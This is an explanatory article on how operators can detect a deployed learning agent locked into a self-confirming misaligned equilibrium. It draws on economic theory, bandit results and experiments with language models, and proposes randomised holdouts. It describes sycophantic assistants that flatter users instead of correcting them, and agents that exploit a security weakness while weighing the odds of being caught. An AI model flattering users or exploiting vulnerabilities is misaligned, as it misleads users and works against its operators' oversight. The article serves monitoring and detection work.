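# Detecting that a deployed learning agent is stuck in a self-justifying misaligned equilibrium

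## What does it mean for a deployed agent to be stuck in a self-justifying misaligned equilibrium?

A deployed learning agent is an AI system in use that changes its behaviour based on the results of its actions. The change can be in its weights (the numerical parameters set by training), in a memory it keeps between sessions, or only in its context, the text it is currently working from. Examples include pricing programs, recommendation systems and chat assistants that retrain on user ratings. Unlike an ordinary statistical model, these agents collect their own data. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a firm that sets high prices and so observes demand only at high prices. Its sales records don't show what a low price would have earned, no matter how long it keeps them.

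A deployed learning agent can settle on a bad action and then gather only data that support it. Its operators, the people who run the agent and can change, log or override what it does, then see the same behaviour day after day and records that support it. A system that had found the best action would look much the same, so the practical problem is to tell the two apart.

Suppose an assistant's users often assert something false. The assistant can flatter them by agreeing, or it can honestly correct them. Users approve of each answer or don't, and the assistant adjusts to earn more approval. Its operators, however, want users to come away with the right answer. If the assistant now agrees with everybody, agreement may really be the best it can do, or the assistant may have stopped finding out how users would respond to a correction.

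### How wrong beliefs survive

The agent gets stuck through a loop in which its actions produce data, the data shape its beliefs about what its actions lead to, and those beliefs determine its next action. A "belief" here is any estimate of consequences that drives the choice, even a column of numbers in a table. The agent's usual action is the one it has settled on in a given situation, and an alternative action is an available one that it rarely or never takes. Once the agent has a usual action, nearly all its new data concern that action, so its estimates for the alternatives stay where they were.

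Economists studied this problem in people and firms long before anyone asked about it in AI. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) credits the idea to Pierpaolo Battigalli, who called it conjectural equilibrium in 1987, and independently to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, whose term, self-confirming equilibrium, became the usual one. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player does what is best given his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. No player observes anything that contradicts his beliefs, but he may still be wrong about what would happen if he acted differently.

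Self-confirming equilibrium is a permissive concept. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that it requires only that players' beliefs be consistent with what they observe, so it doesn't account for how players might use knowledge of what their opponents want. An assistant trained on a great deal of human writing presumably starts with some idea of how people react to being corrected. An operator can therefore use the concept to identify which errors could survive, but can learn little from it about which ones a well-informed agent is likely to have.

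A deeper problem arises when the agent's model is misspecified, meaning that the set of beliefs it allows does not include the truth. For example, a program that fits only straight lines will never learn a curve, whatever data it sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) introduced an equilibrium concept for agents with misspecified models. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes such agents as using data to choose the best-fitting account of their actions' results, but choosing it "out of a set of mappings that are all wrong".

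A Berk-Nash equilibrium imposes two conditions. The agent's behaviour must be optimal given its belief, and the belief must put all its weight on the candidates that best fit the data which that same behaviour produces. For a single agent the best-fit condition reads:

```
best fit  =  the θ in Θ that minimises   Σ_a  π(a) · D( Q(·|a) , Q_θ(·|a) )

where     D( Q(·|a) , Q_θ(·|a) )  =  Σ_y  Q(y|a) · ln[ Q(y|a) / Q_θ(y|a) ]
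```

Here, a is an action and y is a possible result, such as the user's approval. Q(y|a) is the true probability of y after a, which the agent does not know. Θ is the agent's set of candidate beliefs, θ is one of them, and Q_θ(y|a) is the probability θ assigns to y after a. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. π(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a.

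Esponda and Pouzo choose this measure because, when an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the weight on a worse-fitting candidate shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the difference in misfit. Each action's misfit is weighted by π(a), which is zero for an action the agent never takes, so a belief can be arbitrarily wrong about that action without adding to the sum. Esponda and Pouzo remark that the only limits on such beliefs are those imposed by the set Θ.

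When Θ contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming one. When it does not, the agent can be wrong even about actions it takes all the time. Esponda and Pouzo work through an old story about an instructor who praises or criticises a student after each performance. Performances are independent draws, so a poor one tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor does, but the instructor's model cannot represent this. He sees students do better after criticism and worse after praise, concludes that criticism works, and criticises too much. He has tried both actions many times, and more such trials will not correct his belief.

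Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it must settle. Their agents are also Bayesian, so the theory is at best a close analogy for a language model that learns through gradient updates.

### The flattering assistant in numbers

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to AI systems, with sycophancy, or flattery, as its main example. The agent can either agree with users or correct them, and users either approve or don't. Its model of users is misspecified because it has only one parameter, θ, with users approving of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. The agent therefore cannot represent a world in which users like both.

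Suppose that users approve flattery 70% of the time and would approve honesty 80% of the time. (The two rates are an illustration and do not come from the paper.) Honesty is the better action even by the agent's own standard of approval. The two true rates add up to 150%, though, and the agent's model forces them to add up to 100%. Xu and colleagues show that the best-fitting θ is then a weighted average:

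```
θ  =  (share of flattery) × 0.7  +  (share of honesty) × (1 − 0.8)
```

An agent that only flatters learns θ = 0.7, which is exactly right for flattery. It infers that honesty would win approval 30% of the time, so it never tries honesty. Its belief about honesty is badly off, with a divergence of about 0.53 by the measure above, but this error has zero weight in the sum because the agent is never honest, so the total misfit is zero. The agent's model is misspecified, but its state is also self-confirming in Levine and Fudenberg's sense, because nothing it observes contradicts what it expects.

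If the same agent starts out honest, it learns that users approve of honesty 80% of the time, infers 20% approval for flattery, and stays honest. Both habits are stable, and which one the agent settles into depends on its history. The tipping point is a record with 60% flattery, where the best-fitting θ is exactly one half. The best-fitting belief favours more flattery if the share is above 60% and more honesty if it is below. A few randomly assigned honest answers could therefore show the operators the true 80% while the agent's own best fit still favours flattery.

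Rewarding honesty more does not change an agent that never tries it. If approval of honest answers rises from 80% to 100%, an agent that always flatters still sees 70% approval for flattery, still infers 30% for honesty, and still flatters. The tipping point does rise, from 60% to about 71% flattery, so a record with about 29% honest answers is enough to make the agent switch to honesty, down from about 40%. But an agent that only flatters supplies none of those honest answers itself. Flattery stops being stable only when approval of flattery drops below 50%. This is the main result Xu and colleagues draw from the model, and it gives four regions of behaviour, set out below with what an agent with a correct model would do.

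| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | Agent whose two rates must sum to one | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always ends at flattery | Flattery |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always ends at honesty | Honesty |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either is stable, depending on history | Whichever users approve more |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Neither is stable; it alternates | Whichever users approve more |

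The agent in the last row alternates because of the same arithmetic. If users approve of flattery 40% of the time and honesty 30%, a flattering agent learns that flattery's approval rate is 0.4 and infers that honesty's is 0.6. It switches to honesty, finds a rate of 0.3, infers 0.7 for flattery and switches back. Operators would notice an assistant that kept changing its manner. The row with both rates above one half is more dangerous because the agent behaves steadily and its users are mostly content, even though it may be doing the wrong thing.

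Built-in exploration does not guarantee that an agent will escape the trap. Dai and her co-authors studied this for Thompson sampling, a common method in which the agent draws one model at random from its current beliefs each round and acts as if that model were true. The agent therefore tries unfavoured actions occasionally while it remains uncertain. With two actions and two candidate models that disagree about which action is better, they find three regimes, which correspond fairly closely to the regions in the table. In the first, the self-confirming regime, data from each action support the model that rates that action better. In the second, the same model fits better whichever action is taken. In the third, data from each action count against the model that rates it better, so the agent's beliefs never settle. In the self-confirming regime, the agent becomes nearly certain of one model,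 determined by chance and early history, and its exploration dies away with its uncertainty. If it has settled on the wrong model, it keeps losing at a steady rate indefinitely. Dai and colleagues also argue that, under a mild symmetry assumption, lasting oscillation becomes harder to sustain as the number of candidate models grows, which would make lock-in on one or a few models the more common outcome for complicated agents.

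### An experiment with language models

Xu and colleagues tested their map on six models, which they count as six families: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Newer systems have since overtaken all of them. In each trial, a simulated user said something false, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. It then received a random reward of 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 fixed in advance for each response. The experimenters prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what the setting rewarded. They ran 50 steps at each point on a 10 by 10 grid of possible reward-probability pairs, with only the ten most recent interactions in the model's view, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. They measured how often the model agreed with the user over roughly the last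 ten steps, and how often it switched between the two responses.

The results match the table. When honesty was rewarded more than half the time and flattery less than half, the median rate of flattery was near zero in all six models. When the rates were reversed, the models almost always flattered. When both were rewarded often, flattery rates varied widely across runs, and models often settled on flattery and stayed there even though honesty was a viable choice. Models switched most often when both were rewarded rarely.

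It is unclear how far this result carries over to a deployed assistant. The models learned only in context, with no change to their weights, and their whole experience of the environment was ten lines of text. The environment was also synthetic, with a random number generator in place of users. Xu and colleagues' central assumption is that the models treat agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. They attribute this to the models' earlier training but do not measure it. Most papers in the economic literature also take the agent's misspecification as given, according to *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*. A much simpler rule would produce similar behaviour. An agent that repeats any action recently rewarded more than half the time, and drops any that was not, will also lock in to one action when both are usually rewarded and keep switching when both rarely are.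 The experiment is good evidence that language models can show this pattern of behaviour, but weaker evidence about the beliefs behind it.

### Three causes of the same behaviour

An assistant that always agrees may do so for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The numerical example isolates one reason, wrong beliefs about untried actions. In that example, honesty would earn more approval than flattery, in line with the operators' own preference, and the agent flatters only because it underestimates the approval honesty would earn. It would switch to honesty if it had the true figure and a model able to represent it.

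A different cause is biased feedback, meaning a reward or approval signal that ranks actions differently from the outcome the operator cares about. If the two rates are swapped, so that users approve flattery 80% of the time and honesty 70%, an agent that knows both figures perfectly will flatter, because it maximises approval. The fault is in the feedback, not in the agent's beliefs about it. Xu and colleagues think this is common in practice, because human raters and the reward models trained on their ratings often favour agreement and confidence over correctness. Their account of sycophancy combines the two causes, with a misspecified agent learning from biased approval. The causes may well occur together in a live system, but they are worth separating because more experience of honesty can correct a wrong belief, while under biased feedback it can only confirm that flattery earns more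 approval.

The remaining possibility is that the agent's decisions produce the outcomes that confirm them. Suppose that months of agreement teach users to expect it, and their approval of a correction falls from 80% to 40%. The assistant's low estimate of how users respond to honesty is now roughly accurate because of its own conduct. An operator who tried a few corrections on these users would see them received badly and might conclude that the agent had been right all along. The models described so far leave this out. Xu and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which the chance of approval after a given action doesn't depend on how often the agent has taken it. Once past actions change that chance, the approval that honesty would get depends on whether the assistant corrects users today, while they are accustomed to flattery, or stays honest long enough for them to get used to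 it.

### What "genuinely optimal" means

An agent is stuck only if something better was available, and "better" has to be defined by some measure and for someone. Xu and colleagues compare the agent with one that has a correct model of its environment and therefore picks whichever action actually wins more approval. Here "better" means better for the agent, measured by its own reward. This is the right standard for detecting a wrong belief, but it can't detect biased feedback, since an agent that flatters because flattery really does win more approval will pass.

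The operator's standard has to refer to the outcome the operator wants. By this standard, the usual action is genuinely optimal if no other action available in the same situation would actually do better on that outcome. For the assistant, the outcome might be whether users come away with the right answer. Someone still has to decide which users count and over what period, because a correction may annoy a user today but help them next month. If the agent's behavior changes what users expect, the comparison has to be between policies followed long enough for expectations to adjust. Users and operators may also want different things. For example, an operator paid by the hour of use has an interest in flattery that its users don't share, and data can't settle whose interest should count.

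Whether an agent is stuck depends on the situation as well as the measure. Xu and colleagues extend their model to a range of prompts, each with its own approval rates for honesty and flattery. They find that flattery can persist on any prompt except those where users mostly approve of honesty and mostly disapprove of flattery. An assistant may therefore do the best thing on arithmetic questions but be stuck on questions about the user's business plan, and an average over all its conversations could hide this completely.

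A self-justifying misaligned equilibrium is a stable state in which an agent behaves in a way its operators would reject, and that behaviour produces the data that make it look best to the agent. Signs that a state is stable and self-supporting are not evidence that the operators would reject the behaviour. In the earlier example, the assistant that started out honest gets approval for honesty from users 80% of the time. It expects 20% approval for flattery and will never find out that the true figure is 70%. Its belief about the alternative is as wrong as the flatterer's, and its records are just as free of contradiction, but it is behaving as the operators want.

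A mistaken belief can also be the only thing keeping an agent honest. Suppose users approve of flattery 80% of the time and honesty 70% of the time, but the agent can only model the two as opposites, so that a high approval rate for one implies a low rate for the other. If the agent starts out honest, it may settle on honesty because both rates are above one half. An agent with a correct model would flatter, so an operator who corrected the agent's beliefs without first fixing the feedback would make its behaviour worse.

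Xu and colleagues call good behaviour of this sort "brittle alignment". The term comes from their separate model of deception, in which an agent that never deceives learns nothing about its chances of getting caught, while an overconfident deceiver keeps meeting failures that its beliefs cannot explain. The agent that never deceives is safe as long as it fears detection, but it has never tested that fear, so nothing in its experience would contradict a more optimistic guess. An operator who checks only whether behaviour is steady and whether the agent's predictions match its records would pass both the honest assistant and the flattering one.

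## Why do the agent's own data look consistent, and what can they still reveal?

If an agent's log contains only its usual action, no test can show whether that action is the best one. A cleverer test or a longer record of the same action doesn't help, and this can be proved in a few lines.

### Two worlds with the same log

Consider an assistant that always flatters, and two worlds it might be working in. Users approve of flattery 70% of the time in both. In the 80% world, they would approve of honesty 80% of the time, so the assistant is stuck. In the 30% world, they would approve of honesty only 30% of the time, and flattery really does win more approval. The log lists each action and the user's response to it. Its probability is a product with one term per conversation:

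```
P( log | world )  =  Π_t  P( a_t | everything before t ) · Q_world( y_t | a_t )
```

Here, a_t is the action in conversation t and y_t is the response. The first factor is the same in both worlds because it depends only on how the agent works and what has happened to it so far. The second factor is the probability of the response given the action taken. Since every action is flattery, this is 0.7 for an approval and 0.3 for a disapproval in both worlds. The 80% and 30% figures never enter the product, so each possible log has the same probability in both worlds.

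A test is a rule that turns a log into an alarm or no alarm. If every log is equally likely in both worlds, any such rule raises the alarm equally often in both. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy assistants will then catch only 5% of stuck ones, which is no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. More conversations would not help, because each one multiplies the log's probability by the same number in both worlds.

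The same reasoning applies to anything the log leaves out. If the log records users' approval but not whether they learned the right answer, two worlds that differ only in what users learned will produce identical logs.

After one honest answer, the log is no longer equally probable in both worlds. If the user approves of the answer, the log becomes about 2.7 times as probable in the 80% world as in the 30% world (0.8/0.3). If the user disapproves, it becomes about 0.29 times as probable (0.2/0.7). The proof therefore applies only to actions missing from the log, and it assumes that the operators have no outside knowledge that rules out one of the two worlds.

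### Comparing the agent's model with rivals

Operators could instead fit a different model of users to the same log and see whether it fits better. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studied an agent that applies this check to itself. The agent starts with one model and compares it with a rival. After every round, it calculates the probability of the whole record under each model, averaging over the model's parameter values with the agent's initial beliefs as weights. It switches to the rival when the record's probability under the rival, divided by its probability under the current model, exceeds a fixed threshold greater than one.

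Ba calls a model globally robust if, from some starting beliefs, the agent has a positive probability of settling on it permanently against any rival model, even one that contains the truth. Wrong models can meet this standard. Ba proves that a model is globally robust if and only if it has a "p-absorbing" self-confirming equilibrium, meaning that an agent using only that model would, with positive probability, eventually take only equilibrium actions.

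The absorbing condition is needed because an agent does not always stay in a self-confirming equilibrium. In Ba's example, an agent picks action 1 or action 3 and earns the absolute value of a random number whose true average is 1 whichever action it takes. The agent believes the average is ω minus its action, where ω could be 1, 2 or 3. If it is sure that ω is 2, it expects an average of 1 from action 1 and −1 from action 3, which are equally good in absolute value, and taking action 1 confirms the belief exactly. However, an agent that starts out unsure never becomes completely certain that ω is 2. Under action 1, the averages predicted by ω = 1 and ω = 3 are equally far from the true one, so the relative probability the agent assigns to these two values drifts at random. Whenever ω = 1 becomes sufficiently more likely than ω = 3, action 3 looks strictly better, so the agent repeatedly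 leaves the equilibrium.

The flattering assistant has no such tie, because it expects 70% approval from flattery and 30% from honesty. After a long record, ordinary fluctuations in approval won't close that gap. Its state is absorbing, so the assistant can keep its wrong model even after comparing it with the true one. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the paper, Ba stresses that this can happen even with infinite data.

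Whether the agent's model survives depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Ba shows that they must be entrenched, meaning already concentrated near the equilibrium belief. If they are more spread out, it is possible to construct a rival model that the agent is certain to switch to. This is of little use to operators who first encounter the agent after it has settled. Trying a great many rivals does not help either, because with no limit on their number, even the true model can be abandoned for one that happens to fit the noise.

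*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020) reaches a similar result by studying a large population of agents that share a model. A few agents adopt a broader model, and models that lead to higher payoffs spread. A self-confirming equilibrium survives the introduction of any broader model because the old model already fits the data perfectly. The broader model cannot fit better and gives its users no reason to act differently. Fudenberg and Lanzani deliberately leave out forced experimentation, which they note could dislodge these equilibria by showing agents the results of actions they do not normally take.

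An agent could also distrust its model without having a rival in mind. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes one that judges each action partly by how badly it could turn out if the truth were somewhat different from the agent's models. The amount of doubt depends on how well those models have explained the past:

```
doubt after t rounds  =  LLR_t / ( c · t )
```

LLR_t is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much more probable the record is under the best-fitting distribution from a much broader set than under the agent's own best model. The constant c sets how strongly the agent reacts. An agent that follows this rule becomes most confident when its error is about an action it never tries. For the flattering assistant, θ = 0.7 already matches the approval rate of flattery, so the average misfit per round shrinks to zero, and so does the assistant's doubt.

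Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule gives the agent a long-run average payoff at least close to what its safest action guarantees. If the agent's models are nearly right, it loses little more than an agent whose models include the truth could already lose to self-confirming traps. The rule doesn't remove those traps, and this kind of doubt makes an agent act cautiously rather than explore. In one of Lanzani's examples, a taxpayer who can't make sense of his tax bills responds by working less, which limits his exposure to a tax schedule he doesn't understand.

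### Errors about actions the agent does take

An agent's own data can contradict some of its wrong beliefs. The instructor who thinks criticism works, for example, is wrong about something he does every day. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that an equilibrium based on this kind of error can be overturned if the agent adopts a broader model. In their example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 42 − 4 × price, so the low price sells 34 units for revenue of 68 and the high price sells 2 units for revenue of 20. The seller considers only demand curves with slopes between 1.5 and 2.5 and intercepts between 28 and 32. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the low price a quarter of the time and believes that average sales are 30 − 2.5 × price. This belief predicts sales of 25 units at the low price and 5 at the high one, and both predictions conflict with the sales records. A seller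 who allows for a slightly steeper slope fits the records better and switches to the low price, which is more profitable.

But a model that fits the data better can lead to worse behaviour. In a second version, the seller considers slopes from 3 to about 3.3 and intercepts from 33 to 40. In one equilibrium, he charges the low price 35 times out of 36. He expects to sell about 33.3 units at the low price and sells 34, while at the high price he expects 6.7 and sells 2. The bigger error is at the high price, but nearly all the data come from the low one, where demand is slightly stronger than expected. Fitting a slightly broader model therefore raises the estimate of demand overall and makes the high price look better, although it earns less. An operator who finds errors in an agent's predictions knows that its model is wrong, but refitting the model to the same log may make the agent's choices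 worse.

The deception model of Xu and colleagues gives a sharper contrast between visible and invisible errors. Their agent can exploit a security weakness or report it. Reporting always earns 10 points. Exploiting earns 100 points if the agent gets away with it and loses 100 if it is caught. The two choices have the same expected score when the probability of being caught is (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45. Above that, reporting is better.

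Suppose the true risk of failure is 60%, but the agent cannot believe it is above 10%. The agent always exploits because it expects to earn at least 80 points per attempt on average, but it actually loses 20. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because 10% is the closest the agent's beliefs can get to the truth, but it is not self-confirming. Anyone who compares the agent's predictions with its record can see that it expects at most one failure in ten attempts but gets about six. Six failures in ten attempts are about 1,800 times as probable under a 60% risk as under a 10% risk.

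Xu and colleagues tested this model on the same six language models they used in their flattery tests. They varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in eleven steps and ran each setting ten times for 50 rounds. The model could see the last ten rounds. They set its beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. The overconfident version played a hacker who puts the risk below 10% and rarely updates that estimate. The pessimistic version played a cautious security researcher who puts it above 90%. A third version estimated the risk from its own record but had to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

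The overconfident agents exploited nearly every time, even as the risk of being caught approached 100%. The pessimistic agents almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. The third group exploited less as the risk rose, but often kept exploiting some of the time above the 45% threshold.

The pessimistic agents illustrate the two-world argument. If an agent only reports, its log shows 10 points for every action at all eleven levels of risk. At zero risk, exploiting would have earned 100 points every time, but the log contains no evidence of this. Operators would be glad the agent missed that chance, but the log would also hide a missed chance to do something good. The overconfident agents' logs change with the true risk because those agents are repeatedly exposed to it.

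The experiment is weaker evidence about how such beliefs arise, because the prompt told the overconfident agents what to believe and told them not to learn from failure. Xu and colleagues take the result as support for their claim that an agent's built-in beliefs, rather than the real risks, determine its behaviour, but a model that simply follows instructions would produce the same result. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces agents that cannot learn from repeated failure.

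### How early bad luck becomes permanent

An agent can get stuck even when its model is correctly specified. Suppose the assistant keeps a separate approval estimate for each action, so it can learn that users like both flattery and honesty. Its estimate for flattery is already accurate, at 70%. It tries honesty five times and then commits to whichever action has the higher estimate. Users approve of honesty 80% of the time, but the assistant will abandon it if three or fewer of the five users approve, which has a probability of about 26%.

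The assistants that give up honesty are left with an average estimate of about 55% for it, and they collect no more data on it. Those that had better luck stay honest and learn the true rate of 80%. Across many assistants, the average estimate is about 73%, which is too low even though each trial was fair. This happens because assistants stop testing honesty after bad luck, so only overestimates get corrected.

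In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that when earlier results influence what data are collected next, and the procedure meets certain natural conditions, the average observed result of an action tends to be lower than its true average. Their example is a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that show early promise, and so underestimates the treatments' effects. They also offer a correction, which reduced the bias and the estimation error in their experiments. The recorded average of an abandoned action is therefore probably too low. A correction can't replace missing data, though, and a stuck assistant may have tried being honest only a few times, long ago.

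Ba finds the same asymmetry between good and bad expectations in an example about investors. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never discover their mistake, while extremely optimistic ones buy shares and gradually learn what the market is like. Similarly, an agent that overrates an action it hasn't tried will soon try it, so the errors that last are mostly underestimates of what the alternatives would achieve.

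More trials at the start make bad luck less likely but don't rule it out. If the assistant tries honesty 20 times before committing, its chance of wrongly giving up honesty falls from 26% to about 9%. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) works out when this risk disappears. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. A greedy learner always takes the action that currently looks best. The bandit is structured if the learner knows something in advance about how the rewards may be related, which limits the possible worlds it has to consider.

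The answer depends on whether the true world has a "decoy". A decoy is another possible world in which some action that is inferior in the true world yields exactly the same but is the best action available. A greedy learner that settles on this action collects data that fit both worlds equally well. If there is no decoy, knowing what any inferior action yields is enough to show that it is inferior. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* proves that the greedy learner's average loss per round is sure to shrink to zero, whatever data it starts with, if and only if there is no decoy. When there is one, the learner can fail, although the probability may be quite low.

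For the flattering assistant, the 30% world is a decoy for the 80% world, because flattery wins 70% approval in both but is the best action only in the 30% world. The two-world argument applies exactly when this decoy condition holds. Suppose the operators had surveyed users and established that honesty never wins less than 75% approval. This would rule out the 30% world and every other world in which flattery, at 70%, is the best action. The operators could then use a log of nothing but flattery to prove that flattery is not the best way to win approval. They have to apply the condition to the worlds that they themselves consider possible, because a misspecified agent may have excluded the true one.

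### What operators can find in the log

The most direct check on actions the agent does take is calibration, which compares the results the agent predicted with the actual results. The overconfident exploiter fails this check quickly. If the true risk were 10%, it would be caught four or more times in ten attempts only about 1.3% of the time, but at a 60% risk this happens about 95% of the time. An alarm triggered by being caught at least four times in ten attempts would detect nearly every such agent with few false alarms. The check requires the agent's predictions. A pricing program may store these routinely, but a chat assistant usually doesn't, so its operators have to get them some other way.

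Operators should compare predictions and results separately for each action, because a good fit on the usual action can hide a bad fit elsewhere. Suppose the assistant with the one-parameter model flatters 90% of the time and is honest the other 10%. Its best-fitting θ is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. It predicts 65% approval for flattery and gets 70%, a small error that operators might blame on a change in the mix of users. For honesty, it predicts 35% and gets 80%. Averaged over all conversations, the gap is only nine percentage points. Averaging over different kinds of question can also hide errors. An assistant that predicts 70% approval everywhere will look well calibrated if it gets 90% on half its questions and 50% on the rest.

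A log can also show that an agent is oscillating. Xu and colleagues measured this with a flip rate, the share of steps at which the agent's action differs from its previous one. If an agent flatters with probability s, independently in each round, its expected flip rate is 2s(1 − s), which is at most 50%. A rate well above 50% is therefore a sign that each action is driving the agent to the other one.

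Oscillation can have other causes. Lanzani describes an agent whose doubts fade while it takes a cautious action, because its models explain the results well. It then tries a bolder action, gets results it can't explain, and retreats. He uses this to account for cycles in monetary policy. Such cycles can include long stretches of steady behaviour, so a flip rate calculated over a few days might miss them. A low flip rate also doesn't show that an agent is aligned, since an assistant that always flatters has a flip rate of zero.

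The simplest check is to look for actions missing from the data. For each kind of situation, operators can list the available actions and record how often the agent took each one, when it last did so, and with what results. An assistant might have corrected users thousands of times on arithmetic but never on their business plans. If an assistant gave five honest answers to one kind of question in its first week, only three were approved, and it has given none since, that record would fit the pattern of an action abandoned after bad luck. Occasional departures from the usual action may also let operators estimate what the alternative achieves, if they can work out why the departures occurred.

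Making this list is harder for a chat assistant than for a seller with two prices. The assistant's possible answers are practically unlimited, so someone has to sort them into types, such as agreeing and correcting, and the log won't reveal a type that nobody defined. For example, the list may omit a gentle correction that begins by acknowledging what the user got right, even though users might approve of that answer most. When an action's count is zero, the operators can't tell from the log whether it would do better, so they have to ask whether anything else they know about their users rules that out.

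## What do randomly assigned actions show, and how many are needed?

If an action is missing from the log, operators can substitute it for the agent's choice in a small, random share of decisions. With the flattering assistant, some users who would have heard agreement get a correction instead. Their responses show how users react to corrections, regardless of what the agent believes.

### How to override the agent

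Operators first choose which alternatives to try and in which situations. When a conversation fits one of those situations, a program outside the agent draws a random number and, say, 5% of the time makes the assistant correct the user. The overridden conversations form a randomised holdout, a randomly chosen share of decisions in which something else replaces the agent's usual behaviour. For every conversation, overridden or not, the log records the situation, the action assigned, the action the user received, the user's response, and the action's probability of being chosen, called its propensity.

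The agent must not influence which conversations the program picks. If an assistant chose when to be honest, it might correct only users who sound unsure, and those users may welcome a correction more than others would. Even if 90% of them approved, operators would learn little about everyone else. With a random draw, the corrected users differ from the rest only by chance, so a large difference in approval must come from the answers.

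For the same reason, operators should group conversations by the action assigned, even when the assistant did something else. Suppose the assistant ignores the instruction to be honest whenever a user sounds angry. If operators move those conversations out of the honest group, only the easier users remain in it, and honesty appears to work better than it does. An assistant can also follow the instruction only partly, by hiding the correction among praise, so someone has to read a sample of the overridden answers to check that users got a correction.

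Propensities matter when they differ between situations. If operators override half of the conversations about arithmetic but only 1% of those about business plans, the honest group will be mostly arithmetic conversations, and a simple comparison will mix the effects of honesty and topic. To separate them, operators can compare conversations within each topic or weight each conversation by one over its propensity.

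The comparison is a difference between two averages and doesn't use the agent's model, so it holds even if the agent can't represent the truth. But it only covers the outcome recorded in the log. If that outcome is approval, the comparison shows a difference in approval, and approval may itself be misleading.

### How many honest answers are enough

Ten honest answers are usually enough to distinguish a world where users approve of honesty 80% of the time from one where they approve 30% of the time. Users will approve of six or more of the ten about 97% of the time in the first world and about 5% of the time in the second. But operators rarely know that the rate must be one of these two. They want to know whether honesty's approval rate is higher than flattery's 70%, and the ten-point gap between 80% and 70% is much harder to detect.

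Let p_H be the true approval rate for honesty, p_F the rate for flattery, and Δ the gap between them. With n honest answers and m flattering ones, chance alone makes the observed gap vary around Δ with a standard error of

```
SE  =  √[ p_H(1 − p_H)/n  +  p_F(1 − p_F)/m ]
```

The usual test raises an alarm when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if there is no real gap. For the test to detect a real gap 80% of the time, Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 2.80 in all. With a 5% holdout there are 19 flattering answers for each honest one, so m = 19n. Setting Δ = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

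```
n  =  2.80² × [ p_H(1 − p_H)  +  p_F(1 − p_F)/19 ] / Δ²

   =  7.84 × [ 0.16 + 0.011 ] / 0.01   ≈   134
```

The operators therefore need about 134 honest answers, which a 5% holdout collects in about 2,700 conversations. The figure of 134 is an approximation. A more conservative version of the test, which calculates the standard error as if there were no gap, needs about 160. Because Δ is squared, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. In the table, flattery stays at 70% while honesty moves closer to it.

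| True approval of honesty | Honest answers needed | Conversations at a 5% holdout | Approvals lost if honesty is worse by the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 134 | 2,700 | 13 |
| 75% | 620 | 12,500 | 31 |
| 72% | 4,170 | 83,500 | 83 |
| 71% | 17,000 | 341,000 | 170 |

The last column shows how many approvals are lost to the test if the agent was right all along. If users really approve of honesty only 60% of the time, each of the 134 honest answers loses 0.1 approvals on average, or about 13 in total. The assistant would collect about 1,880 approvals over the same 2,700 conversations, so the loss is less than 1%. When the outcome is a thumbs-up, the test is worth running, because an assistant that is stuck when honesty would earn 80% loses about 270 approvals in that time and keeps losing them at the same rate afterwards.

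A larger holdout gives a result sooner but exposes more users to honest answers. If the assistant were honest half the time, about 580 conversations would be enough, but 290 of them would contain honest answers, more than twice as many as at 5%. Going below 5% reduces the number of honest answers needed only slightly. A 1% holdout still needs about 127 and takes almost 13,000 conversations to collect them.

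Operators should fix the number of answers in advance. If they check the results every day and stop once honest answers seem to be doing worse, they repeat the mistake of the assistant that stopped answering honestly after five unlucky tries. They should also interpret a null result carefully, because the test misses one in five real gaps of ten points. If 134 honest answers earn exactly 70% approval, the same as flattery, the 95% confidence interval runs from about eight points worse than flattery to about eight points better, so honesty could still have a useful advantage.

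### Why the agent may learn nothing from the same answers

Suppose the operators run the 5% holdout, see users approve of honesty 80% of the time, and leave the assistant to draw its own conclusion from the same data. The assistant of Xu and colleagues, which has a single parameter for both approval rates, will go on flattering. Its best-fitting belief is

```
θ  =  0.95 × 0.7  +  0.05 × (1 − 0.8)  =  0.675
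```

This is still above one half, so the agent still favors flattery. It expects 32.5% approval for honesty, although the log shows 80%. A longer test at the same 5% doesn't help, because θ depends on the share of honest answers, not their number. The agent will switch only when more than 40% of the answers in its record are honest.

If the assistant's record already held 100,000 flattering conversations, operators would have to add almost 67,000 honest ones to change its conclusion, though they could know the answer themselves after 134. They therefore have to analyse the randomised data separately, with a method that lets the two rates vary independently.

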